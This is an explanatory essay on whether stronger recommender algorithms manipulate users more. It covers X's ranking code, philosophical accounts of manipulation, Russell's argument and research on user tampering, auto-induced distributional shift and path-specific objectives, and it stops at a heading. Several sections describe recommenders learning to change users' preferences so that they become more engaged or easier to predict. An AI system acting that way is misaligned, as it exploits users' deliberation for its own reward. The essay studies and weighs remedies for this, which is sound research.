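# Do more capable recommender systems manipulate users more effectively?

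## What recommender systems optimise, and what manipulation would mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each person who uses a service. Amazon ran the first widely known one at scale in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. According to Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, social media companies made recommendation a key part of their products only in the 2010s, and TikTok, which appeared in 2016, then built almost everything around it. Recommender systems have become much better since, and many people worry that systems which are better at holding users' attention are also better at changing users. Others think a better recommender only predicts more accurately what people already like. The two sides often mean different things by "better" and by "manipulate", so both words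 need defining before the evidence is discussed.

### One recommendation, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, beginning in March 2023. When a user opens the feed, the system loads a record of what that user recently liked, replied to and shared. It then selects candidates from an enormous stock of posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version of the code from the finished feed back to its sources, and finds that this step gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. The system finds the strangers' posts through a similarity search. According to the notes to X's May release (X, 2026), one model converts the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose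 numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts with muted keywords and anything the user has already seen.

Ranking comes next. For each surviving post, a model estimates the probability of fifteen separate responses, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a follow, a block and a report. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

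score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here p is the predicted probability of a response and w is its weight. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) treats the probabilities as a forecast and the weights as the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In an invented example, a funny clip has a 20% chance of a like, 3% of a repost and 1% of a reply, which gives it a score of 0.265. A provocative question with chances of 4%, 1% and 2% scores 0.300, so it ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the value of a reply to 5.0. If only that number changes, the clip scores 0.180 and the question 0.130, so the clip ranks higher even though the model's forecasts about the user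 are the same.

After scoring, the system lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear too often, sorts the posts, runs a last check for spam and violence, and mixes in advertisements. The user's reaction to each post, or lack of one, is added to the record from which the models learn. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, skipping half the videos, leaves reactions to more than half a million of them. The record is biased because it covers only items the system selected and people pay more attention to those near the top, so a recommender learns partly from the results of its own earlier selections.

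Other platforms follow the same steps and differ mostly in what they measure. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time. Facebook has combined likes, reactions, comments and reshares. Such measures of platform use, including clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits, are commonly called engagement. Companies optimise engagement because they can measure it immediately for every item, whereas nobody can trace next year's revenue to a single post. Engagement may not track what is good for the user.

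### What makes a recommender stronger

A recommender's capability is how well it achieves the objective it is given. When X changed the weight on replies, it changed the objective but not the system's capability. A more capable system produces more of whatever the weights reward. Engineers can make a recommender more capable in four ways.

The most familiar sense of "more capable" is more accurate prediction. Early systems used the rule that customers who bought one thing also bought another. In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a better algorithm and released 100 million film ratings. Researchers then learned to infer hidden attributes of films and viewers from the ratings alone. X now uses a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, and says it has replaced every hand-designed signal with what that model learns from each user's history. When Narayanan wrote, users on most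 platforms engaged with fewer than 1% of recommended items, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. He attributed the low rates to people being hard to predict, and thought the algorithms were much more accurate about crowds than about individuals.

A recommender can also model how items affect one another. A song that works after one track may grate after another, and Spotify has to build playlists whose songs fit together. X's ranker is designed to score each post independently of the other candidates, which keeps scores consistent and lets the company store and reuse them. Only the later correction for repeated authors accounts for what else is in the feed. A system that chose whole sequences could exploit effects that X's ranker cannot represent, such as one alarming video priming a viewer for the next.

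Recommenders also differ in their planning horizon. A myopic recommender picks each item for its immediate payoff, while a long-horizon one picks items for their total payoff over many future interactions. Long-horizon recommenders usually use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. Much of the worry about manipulation depends on this difference, because only a long-horizon system is optimised for later payoffs, which depend on how today's recommendation changes the user.

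Finally, a recommender can draw on a wider range of content. Netflix had about 18,000 titles at the time of its prize. A feed limited to friends' posts has perhaps a few hundred new items a day to rank, while X's retrieval model searches posts from the whole platform. A larger pool can include items that even an unchanged ranking model would score higher.

A company that announces a "new algorithm" may have changed all four at once, along with its weights, which makes it very hard to tell afterwards which change affected users.

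### Behaviour change, preference shift and manipulation

People confuse three effects when they say that an algorithm "changed" someone. The first is behaviour change, a difference in what people do while the system is acting on them. If a service improves its ranking and a viewer watches twenty more minutes a night, that is behaviour change, even if the viewer returns to the old level as soon as the service restores the old ranking. The second is preference shift, a change in what a person would choose or value that persists when they choose from a menu the system did not arrange. Detecting it requires taking the person out of the feed and seeing what they pick.

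A feed can easily show a user many posts on one topic without shifting their preferences. In the Harvard Gazette's *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'*, a collection of faculty views from September 2026, the education researcher Emily Weinstein recalls a 17-year-old whose feed had filled up with posts about prom. The girl was tired of them but did not think they had changed how she felt about prom itself. She may be wrong, since people are poor judges of what influences their own tastes.

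Manipulation is, roughly, influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's deliberation instead of offering reasons or useful options. It is defined by how the influence works, not by how large or lasting its effect is. A shop can manipulate a customer into a single purchase without changing their tastes, while a good teacher may change a student's tastes for life and manipulate no one. Some technical work has equated manipulation with any significant change in preference. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) rejects this definition because people can change without being manipulated, and many changes benefit them, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed.

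Beyond the rough guide, the definition is in dispute. Three cases show where the main accounts disagree.

- **The jazz playlist.** A listener has never cared for jazz. Her music service slips a piano trio into her mix now and then. She skips the first few, later stops skipping, and a year on she is buying tickets to a jazz club with no prompting from any app.
- **The autoplay queue.** A viewer sits down for one episode. The service starts the next by itself, and then another, and at two in the morning he wishes he had gone to bed. He is no fonder of the series than before.
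- **The anger feed.** A user tends to reply to posts that annoy her, so the system shows her more of them. After some months she is angrier about politics than she was, and the system can forecast her reactions more easily.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This is probably the most influential account of manipulation among people who write about technology. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of conversational AI, still uses the idea, defining AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the system hides from the user.

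The account explains what is troubling about the anger feed, where the user does not know that her own replies are bringing her the posts she sees. It handles the other two cases less well. Little about the autoplay queue is hidden, since the viewer knows that another episode is about to start and can see the button that stops it. The jazz playlist looks worse than the queue on this account, because the listener did not know that the service was testing her for new tastes, yet hardly anyone would complain about the playlist.

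Philosophers have found a similar problem outside technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are standard examples of manipulation, yet they are rather hard to overlook. Some defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden reply that the manipulator's intention stays hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that either.

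Hiddenness also does little to distinguish manipulative recommenders from other recommenders. Carroll and colleagues observe that many AI systems may already count as covert because few people understand how they work. Publishing code helps only partly. Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen points at which X's running system depended on something missing from the 2025 release, including the production values of the ranking weights. X has since published weights, but according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, it withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. These disclosures make the influence less hidden, but they probably do not make the anger feed less manipulative, since a user who looks up how much weight a reply carries will be just as angry as before. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening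 the EU AI Act*, take what seems the sensible position that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but can mislead.

### Failing to respect reflective choice

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) writes that manipulation does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Both definitions allow for degrees. Subliminal advertising is at the manipulative end, a sign warning of deer on the road is not manipulation at all, and a website redesigned to draw customers to its most expensive products is somewhere in between.

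In the Harvard Gazette, Sunstein applied the idea to feeds. He likes recommendation algorithms but worries about those that exploit people's lack of information or their biases, such as limited attention and a focus on the short term. He advises people to pause and ask whether, on reflection, they want to spend time or money on what the system recommends.

Unlike the hidden-influence account, this account classes the autoplay queue as manipulative. The queue works because stopping takes a small effort at a moment when the viewer is tired and the next episode has already begun. It also leaves viewers with a justified sense of betrayal afterwards, which Sunstein calls a frequent mark of manipulation. Regret alone is weak evidence of manipulation, since people also regret staying up late with a good novel. It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to the ranking algorithm. Narayanan notes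 that companies use behavioural expertise to design the interface, while the algorithm mostly finds patterns in data. Autoplay is part of the interface, and a service could combine it with a strong or a weak recommender.

The jazz playlist seems less manipulative under this definition, but people don't come to like a piano trio by deliberating. Sunstein concedes in a footnote that some judgments, such as immediate attraction to a food, are properly automatic, and that his definition may not settle whether a non-rational effort to change them is manipulative. Musical taste looks like a judgment of that sort. A plausible answer is that the playlist exploits no weakness, because the listener could hear the music, skip it and make up her own mind over a year. But that answer relies more on the idea of a fair chance to choose than on the idea of reflection.

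The anger feed is the hard case because anger can crowd out thought, yet plenty of emotional influence is innocent. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new, and a user may be angry because she has learned of a real injustice. Rival accounts treat manipulation as a kind of trickery that puts people in faulty states of mind. In Robert Noggle's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an emotion is faulty if it does not suit the situation, and attention is faulty if too much of it goes to something less relevant. This account fits the anger feed rather well, because even if each post is true and each angry reaction is justified, forty a day could give the user a badly distorted sense of proportion about public life.

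### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues had the more practical aim of finding properties that someone might measure in an AI system. They describe four criteria from which one could build a definition of manipulation, and the difficulties with each, but do not offer a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. In a causal diagram, this incentive exists if a path runs from the system's choice, through the user's state of mind, to the system's later reward. The system may still fail to act on the incentive because it lacks the data or ability. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect its objective, which doesn't imply that it is conscious. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying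 to change them. The system harms the person if they would have been better off, on balance, had it not acted.

In the anger feed, a myopic ranker moves infuriating posts up because they draw replies today, and the user's growing anger is a by-product. A long-horizon system might show her the same posts in the same order because a user who is angry next month will be more active and easier to predict. She could not tell the two feeds apart, but if manipulation requires an intent to change her, only the long-horizon system manipulates. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers alternatives to finding intent in the system itself, such as attributing the designers' intentions to it or asking what effects they could have foreseen, as negligence law does. Since a recommender may have a built-in incentive to make its users more predictable, a court that asked about foreseeable effects would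 not need to establish that the software planned them.

Carroll and colleagues argue against dropping harm from the list and treating all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed. Their example is a system that learns the best order in which to set mathematics exercises. Its purpose is to change what students believe, and it is useful only if it does so. They add that a person can consent to influence by asking for it. A listener who tells her music service to teach her jazz has consented, and the resulting playlist does her no harm. The autoplay queue has a clear incentive (watch time) and could plausibly cause harm, but it is only partly covert and may involve no planning.

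Harm is hard to establish because people change anyway. To say that the feed made someone worse off, one must know how they would have changed without it, which researchers call their natural shift. But "without it" could mean a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's app or no app, and each gives a different answer. There is also no neutral way to decide which changes are harmful, since a user who has become angrier may think she now sees things more clearly.

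### The question, stated precisely

None of these accounts gives a test that one could simply run on a recommender. The most workable element they share is the user's own considered judgment, which Sunstein's question calls for and which Carroll and colleagues also suggest collecting. A platform could ask people how much time they would want to spend on it next month, then ask them after a change whether they approve of the change. Both answers are necessary because people whose tastes have shifted will often judge the shift by their new tastes, so their approval may itself be a product of the influence. An earlier refusal isn't decisive either, since the jazz listener might well have said no at the start.

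Comparing two algorithms is easier to make exact, because nobody has to decide what life without a recommender would have looked like. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a weak or a strong recommender with the same stock of content, interface and weights. They record what each person picks from a neutral menu before and after, and call the average change D. Drift unrelated to the feed will be equal on average in both groups, so the difference D(strong) − D(weak) reflects the algorithm alone. Holding content fixed excludes gains from a wider range of items, so what varies is accuracy, the modelling of how items interact, and the planning horizon. The question is then whether a stronger algorithm, with users and content held fixed, produces larger shifts in what people do and want, and if so, whether those people would reject the shifts on reflection.

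## The case that stronger optimisation brings stronger influence over users

The best-known version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes an algorithm whose only goal is to maximise clicks. He thinks it can get more clicks by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict than by just learning what each user likes to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and holds such algorithms partly responsible for the resurgence of fascism.

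Russell explained the mechanism in more detail in a podcast for the World Economic Forum. The algorithm represents a person only as a click history, perhaps the last hundred or thousand items and whether each was clicked. Training gradually adjusts a policy, the rule that uses this history to pick the next item, to raise the long-run rate of clicking. A rule that scores well may send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else". This can happen without anyone intending it, and Russell thinks the companies did not intend it. Each nudge is small, but a heavy user receives hundreds a day. Russell concludes that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome", which he admits sounds like a paradox, because future systems with a working model of human psychology could be much more effective.

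Russell's evidence does not fully support this claim about today's feeds. In the podcast he called the available data suggestive but not conclusive. In written testimony to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he based the claim on theoretical analysis and simulations, and said that the platforms' secrecy made large experiments impossible. He appealed to common sense for the link between extremism and predictability, which seems a little hasty, since someone who watches only football highlights is also very predictable. But the argument about capability can be made about any recommender that maximises engagement, without assuming that extremism makes users predictable or that existing systems already work this way.

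### The premises

1. What a recommender shows people affects their later states, such as their habits, moods, beliefs and tastes.
2. Some of those states produce more engagement than others.
3. The objective rewards engagement and puts no price on changing the person.
4. A more capable recommender obtains more of the available reward.
5. So a more capable recommender changes people more.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies in which changes to what people saw altered their behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. It also gives two reasons why a platform would benefit more from some tastes than others. There may be more content for one taste than for another, and a person with a strong preference for one kind of content may engage more than a person with mild preferences for several. The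 paper points out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still perform well by the usual metrics, as long as the user stayed engaged.

The step to the conclusion needs more support, because a recommender can also earn more reward by better matching the tastes people already have, and nothing in the list guarantees that the extra reward comes from changing anyone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides part of that support with a proof. In its setting, a person can be in one of two states, and the system can move the person from the first to the second but not back. Let r₀ be the highest average reward per step that the system can earn while leaving the person alone, and r₁ an average that it can earn after the change, as the changed person evaluates it. If r₁ exceeds r₀ by any fixed margin,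 then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain of r₁ − r₀ arrives at every later step, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss.

Their example is Bob, a man whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy video, so the system loses 100 points, but once he has changed, he values each further video at 100. The system is back to zero after two videos and comes out ahead with the third. The theorem therefore supports the argument for one component of capability, the planning horizon. It describes a perfect optimiser that can predict exactly how Bob will respond. A real recommender has to learn this from noisy data, and sceptics doubt that the signal is strong enough.

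### A two-step example

Suppose a recommender has two topics to choose from and two slots to fill. A user clicks on topic A with probability 0.30, however often she sees it. She clicks on topic B with probability only 0.25, but seeing it once raises her probability of clicking on it later to 0.40. A myopic system compares 0.30 with 0.25 and shows A. A system that gives the next step a weight of γ, between 0 and 1, compares two totals:

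A, then A: 0.30 + 0.30γ

B, then B: 0.25 + 0.40γ

Showing B first loses 0.05 now and gains 0.10 later, so the system switches to B when γ exceeds 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 0.57 for A and 0.61 for B. If the session continues indefinitely, with each further step discounted by another factor of γ, the threshold falls to one third because the same initial loss now brings a gain at every later step.

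Planning ahead isn't enough. If the system wrongly estimates that B will rise only to 0.28, it will show A at any value of γ, since B never seems to overtake A. Showing B therefore depends on both how far ahead the system plans and how accurately it predicts changes in people's preferences. Those changes are harder to learn than what people like today.

B could be jazz, which the user needs to hear once before she begins to enjoy it, or posts that make her angry and keep her coming back. Her click probabilities would be the same in both cases, and so would the calculation that leads the system to choose B. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make the point formally by comparing Bob with Diana, who dislikes her AI personal trainer's nudges when she is tired and welcomes them when she has energy. The two cases have the same states, actions, rewards and transitions, so they are mathematically indistinguishable,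 although most people would object to what happens to Bob and many would approve of what happens to Diana. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that adding information to the model could separate the cases, but they expect that in practice it would be very hard to collect everything that matters. A recommender that learns only from clicks has much less information than such a model would need.

The argument from premises is therefore about influence. It supports a conclusion about manipulation only if many of the profitable changes exploit weaknesses. Russell tries to establish this by appealing to extremism.

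### Incentives to change the user

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tries to specify when a machine-learning system has an incentive to change people. It defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own input data, which for a recommender means its users' reactions. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users like, or by changing who its users are, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. These shifts can be harmless or even the whole purpose of a system, as when a device that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by making collisions rarer. But the designers of a news feed want it to predict people's interests better, and it can get the same score by making those interests easier to predict.

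Krueger and colleagues then call an incentive revealed if a system with enough capacity and training would learn the rewarded behaviour, and hidden if it would not. In the two-step example, showing B yields 0.65 expected clicks over the two steps and showing A yields 0.60, so the incentive to change the user exists whichever system the company runs. It is hidden for the myopic system, which never connects the second click with the first recommendation.

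Changing how a recommender is trained can reveal a hidden incentive to influence its users. Krueger and colleagues examine population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy may be trained only to maximise the next click, but one that happens to have made its users more predictable will score higher, so the method keeps and duplicates it. To isolate the effect, the researchers built a small game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner that considers only the current round should never cooperate. Learners designed this way almost never did under ordinary training, but they often did when the outer selection loop was added.

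Companies may well do something similar by hand. They compare versions of a recommender in A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to different versions, and keep the winner. If a test runs for weeks and the company judges it by return visits, it will favour any version that happens to change users in ways that make them return more often, even if every version ranks items by the next click alone. The relevant horizon is therefore that of the whole selection process, of which the ranking code is only a part.

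*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender changing a user's opinions or preferences as a means to more engagement later. Tampering is "learnable" if influencing the user's preferences would raise the system's expected reward. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. In the two-step example, a system with γ = 0.9 exploits user tampering because it shows B, whereas it would show A in a world where B stayed at 0.25.

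A recommender system can influence users without explicitly modelling their opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their click records are identical, but they will react differently to an article on federal politics. Their preferences are not in the data, but recommendations can still change them, and a learning system can pick up the change from later clicks.

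This also explains why Kasirzadeh and Evans don't expect remedies for reward tampering to carry over. In that related problem, an AI system corrupts the function that computes its reward. Here the reward function stays intact and a click counts for as much as before, but the user has changed. Several remedies for reward tampering require that the hidden quantity the designers want to protect has no effect on what the system observes next. In a recommender, that quantity is the user's taste, and the system would have nothing to learn from if it couldn't observe how taste affects clicks.

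One advantage of the test is that nobody needs to decide whether software has intentions. But researchers can apply the test directly only to simulated users, because nobody can switch off real people's capacity to be influenced. Kasirzadeh and Evans did find exploitation in simulation. "Tampering" is also a loaded word for what the test detects, since a music service that deliberately introduces a listener to jazz would fail too.

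### Whether myopic systems are safer

If the incentive comes from looking ahead, the simplest remedy is to build systems that don't look ahead. The myopic system in the example shows A regardless of what happens to B afterwards. But experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that making a system indifferent to the future is harder than it sounds.

The industry has also been moving in the other direction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing service, now rewards its recommenders for deeper sessions and for retention. One reward is for getting users to adopt uses of the service beyond their established interests. This is close to rewarding the system for choosing topic B, though B may well be a new hobby that users are glad to have found.

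Companies have legitimate reasons to want a longer horizon. Suppose a clickbait item C gets a click with probability 0.35, but disappoints the user so much that her chance of clicking on anything afterwards is 0.20. A myopic system chooses C over A. A system that looks ahead compares 0.35 + 0.20γ with 0.30 + 0.30γ and avoids C once γ exceeds 0.5. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a similar case, and report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that lengthening the horizon has three separate effects. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps; it makes more of them worthwhile for the system; and it takes into account the long-term drawbacks of others that a short-sighted system would keep using. Nobody can say in advance which effect will dominate. Premise 4 may therefore be true and the conclusion still false in a particular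 case, because a better optimiser sometimes gets more reward by leaving users unchanged.

Defenders of Russell's argument can answer that a system that plans further ahead avoids only the harms that eventually reduce engagement. If C had left the user more anxious but just as willing to click, the system would not have avoided it, however far ahead it planned.

Another objection to myopia is that a system can change people without any incentive to do so. Suppose that a user clicks on topic A with probability 0.30 and on topic B with probability 0.29, and that each showing of a topic raises her probability of clicking on it by 0.01. A myopic recommender accurate enough to detect the difference shows A every time, so after twenty showings A is at 0.50 and B is still at 0.29. A less accurate one that can't detect the difference alternates between them, leaving A at 0.40 and B at 0.39. The total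 increase is the same, but the more accurate recommender makes her interests much more lopsided. It would have made the same choices if her interests could not change, so by Kasirzadeh and Evans's test it is not exploiting anything.

Something similar can happen on a real platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a temporary campaign meant to promote a social good. It traces how the recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and reallocated their feeds among categories of content, which made a passing change in engagement last. This can happen without any plan to change users. Because the feeds had changed too, the lasting effect may be a change in behaviour without any shift in preference.

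A stronger recommender could gain influence through planning or through unplanned feedback. If planning is responsible, influence should grow when engineers lengthen the system's horizon, provided the system can learn how people change. If feedback is responsible, influence should grow with accuracy, even in a system that optimises only for immediate results. Much of the literature on incentives concerns planning, but feedback may be more common because it requires much less of the algorithm.

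### Removing the incentive

A more refined proposal lets a system look ahead but stops it from benefiting from changes in the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it, as with political beliefs. Few people would trust an engineer to write down which beliefs users should end up with, so Farquhar and colleagues prefer a system with no incentive to affect those beliefs.

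Their method leaves out of a recommendation's value any effects that run through the delicate channel, the user's preferences, while still counting those that run through harmless ones. To do this, it assumes that the user's preferences will develop as they would under some default. In the two-step example, the simplest default holds B at 0.25. Showing B is then worth 0.25 + 0.25γ, which is less than A's 0.30 + 0.30γ at every γ, so the system shows A however far ahead it looks. It can still aim to keep the user's loyalty through good service, unless the designers have declared loyalty delicate.

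Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice-cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, and the robot could push them into the river. Under the modified objective, the robot takes the long way round, but it uses the short path if the person has fallen in by accident. A recommender of this kind would likewise respond if a user discovered topic B through a friend, but it would have no reason to cause the discovery.

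The method faces the familiar difficulty of knowing how preferences would have changed without the recommender. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method needs, so designers must rely on simulation or further assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a practical problem with the frozen version: if a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a system that still relies on an old model of her will serve her poorly. Updating the model solves this, but the update will also include any changes the system caused, unless someone can distinguish them from the changes that arose independently.

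The method also protects users only if undirected influence is mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut however much someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live with pressure from many directions, but say that stability is an empirical question and hard to prove. Their simulated users were not stable and drifted even under random recommendations.

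Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose penalising recommenders for shifting users' preferences away from what is considered safe. Before deploying a recommender, a company would use past interactions to predict how it would change people's preferences. The company would compare this prediction with a set of "safe" shifts, such as how preferences would move if recommendations were random, and could then penalise the recommender for the difference. Because the penalty depends on the predicted shift, it would cover shifts caused by unplanned feedback as well as those caused by planning. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will also fall on some harmless changes. For example, it might discourage a recommender from helping a listener discover jazz if random recommendations would never have led them to like it.

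## The case that better recommenders mainly serve tastes people already have

Sceptics can accept the theorem about Bob and still doubt that any existing feed behaves as it describes. Zach Freitas-Groff takes this position in the blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). Freitas-Groff agrees that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change what people want, but was surprised by Russell's claim that today's feeds already do. Making people more predictable is hard, and an algorithm can gain much more by showing them things they are already likely to click.

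The post also distinguishes changing a preference from supplying information. Someone who has never heard of a YouTube channel may watch a dozen of its videos after a single recommendation. An algorithm can therefore gain views by introducing people to channels with a long back catalogue, and their later clicks become easier to predict, though their preferences may not have changed. Offering viewers a neutral menu would not distinguish the two effects, because someone who had learned of the channel would now pick it from that menu too. Researchers would also have to tell the comparison group about the channel.

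### Thin evidence for familiar harms

People often claim that recommenders harm their users, but some of the best-known statements of this claim had little evidence behind them. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon urged altruists to work on recommenders. They wrote that optimising for clicks and time spent had made software "extremely addictive", with side effects that included damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked their four linked sources. Two were news articles, which Shah disregards on principle. The third was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and if anything it described people using Facebook to maintain relationships. The fourth did link phones to reduced cognitive capacity, but Shah asked why anyone should blame recommenders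 when email could just as easily be responsible.

Vendrov came to agree with Shah about the evidence, and a note added to the essay in October 2021 describes it as "quite weak and speculative". Shah was unconvinced either way about whether recommenders were harmful, and argued that people can't tell whether changing a recommender will help or hurt if they haven't identified a specific problem.

Vendrov and Shah still disagreed about what recommenders can do. Vendrov held that systems trained with reinforcement learning, then a small but growing share, can carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. Shah thought that most such systems are better understood as repeating what worked in the past. If Shah is right, these systems are less alarming, but they could still influence users. A system could learn that a certain run of posts brought earlier users back, and show the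 same run to the next user, without forming a new plan.

Experiments have since measured the political effects, with mixed results. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found little change in attitudes when they slanted YouTube recommendations. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports an experiment in which turning on X's algorithm did shift opinions. Neither experiment compared a strong algorithm with a weak one.

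### Audiences that were already looking

Many journalists and some scholars have blamed YouTube's recommendations for turning moderate viewers into extremists. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, suggest that much of the audience for extreme videos already existed but had no such videos to watch. One person with a webcam can produce an hour of political video in an hour and live on viewers' donations, whereas television is expensive to make. To explain the demand, they point to unemployment, social isolation and distrust of institutions, which can draw people to the far right before they see any recommendations.

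Munger and Phillips collected about 26,000 videos from 35 right-wing channels and sorted the channels into three groups: conservatives, an openly white-nationalist "alt-right", and an "alt-lite" that enjoyed breaking progressive taboos but mostly avoided explicit antisemitism. Views of the alt-right and alt-lite channels rose from 2013 and then fell steeply from the middle of 2017, even though their creators were uploading more. Views of the conservative channels kept growing or levelled off. YouTube did not begin demoting far-right videos until January 2019, so that change can't explain the fall. Munger and Phillips think many viewers had watched the more extreme channels because these were the closest match they could find, and left when mainstream conservatives began offering videos closer to their politics.

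They call this a hypothesis that fits the trends, which is about the strongest claim the data support. Total views do not show whether any particular viewer changed, and outsiders can't fully separate what viewers wanted from what the algorithm favoured. Eight of the 54 channels they first identified had disappeared before they could collect the videos.

Data on individuals are ambiguous in the same way. In an earlier study, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that many people who commented on alt-right videos had previously commented on milder channels, which they took as a sign of radicalisation. Munger and Phillips objected that the "radicalization pipeline" was a narrative rather than a tested theory. Horta Ribeiro (2019) conceded in a response that they had touched on a key issue. A viewer whom the milder videos had changed would have the same comment history as one who had always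 leaned towards the alt-right and only later found its channels.

Munger and Phillips list accurate matching among the reasons people watch white-nationalist videos. Even on the demand-side account, then, a better recommender could increase viewing of these videos without changing anyone's taste for them, and that could matter a good deal politically.

The account also allows tastes to change. Munger and Phillips worry most about creators who gather committed viewers into communities that reinforce radical ideas. Munger's later book, *The YouTube Apparatus*, describes audiences and creators "radicalizing each other" through likes, views and comments. If that is right, people do most of the persuading, but a more capable recommender may connect them sooner.

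### Users who train their feeds

Sceptics can also point out that users try to influence what they are recommended. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to affect what an algorithm will show them later. They recruited 750 people, had them listen to songs on a purpose-built player in two five-minute sessions, and analysed data from 657 of them. The player picked songs at random for everyone, so participants differed only in what they believed about the algorithm.

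Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third no new information. People in the first group rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 in the second. Separately, half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end of the study. They rated 3.6 more songs than the other half and made three more skips within a song's first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to train the algorithm faster.

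In a survey afterwards, about 47% described changing their behavior on real services to influence their recommendations. That figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and its results varied widely across ten attempts. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others used private browsing or separate accounts to keep a passing interest out of their record.

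These habits give people some way to pull a feed back towards what they want. But because the songs were random, the experiment can show only that people try to train recommenders, not that they succeed. Training a feed also doesn't protect users against changes they haven't noticed or have come to welcome.

The findings also make engagement harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues warn that a new algorithm could get more likes because users enjoy its suggestions less and are trying to correct it. A company would take the extra likes as a sign that the update had succeeded, and a critic might take them as a sign of growing influence, even though users' tastes had not changed.

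### The noise objection

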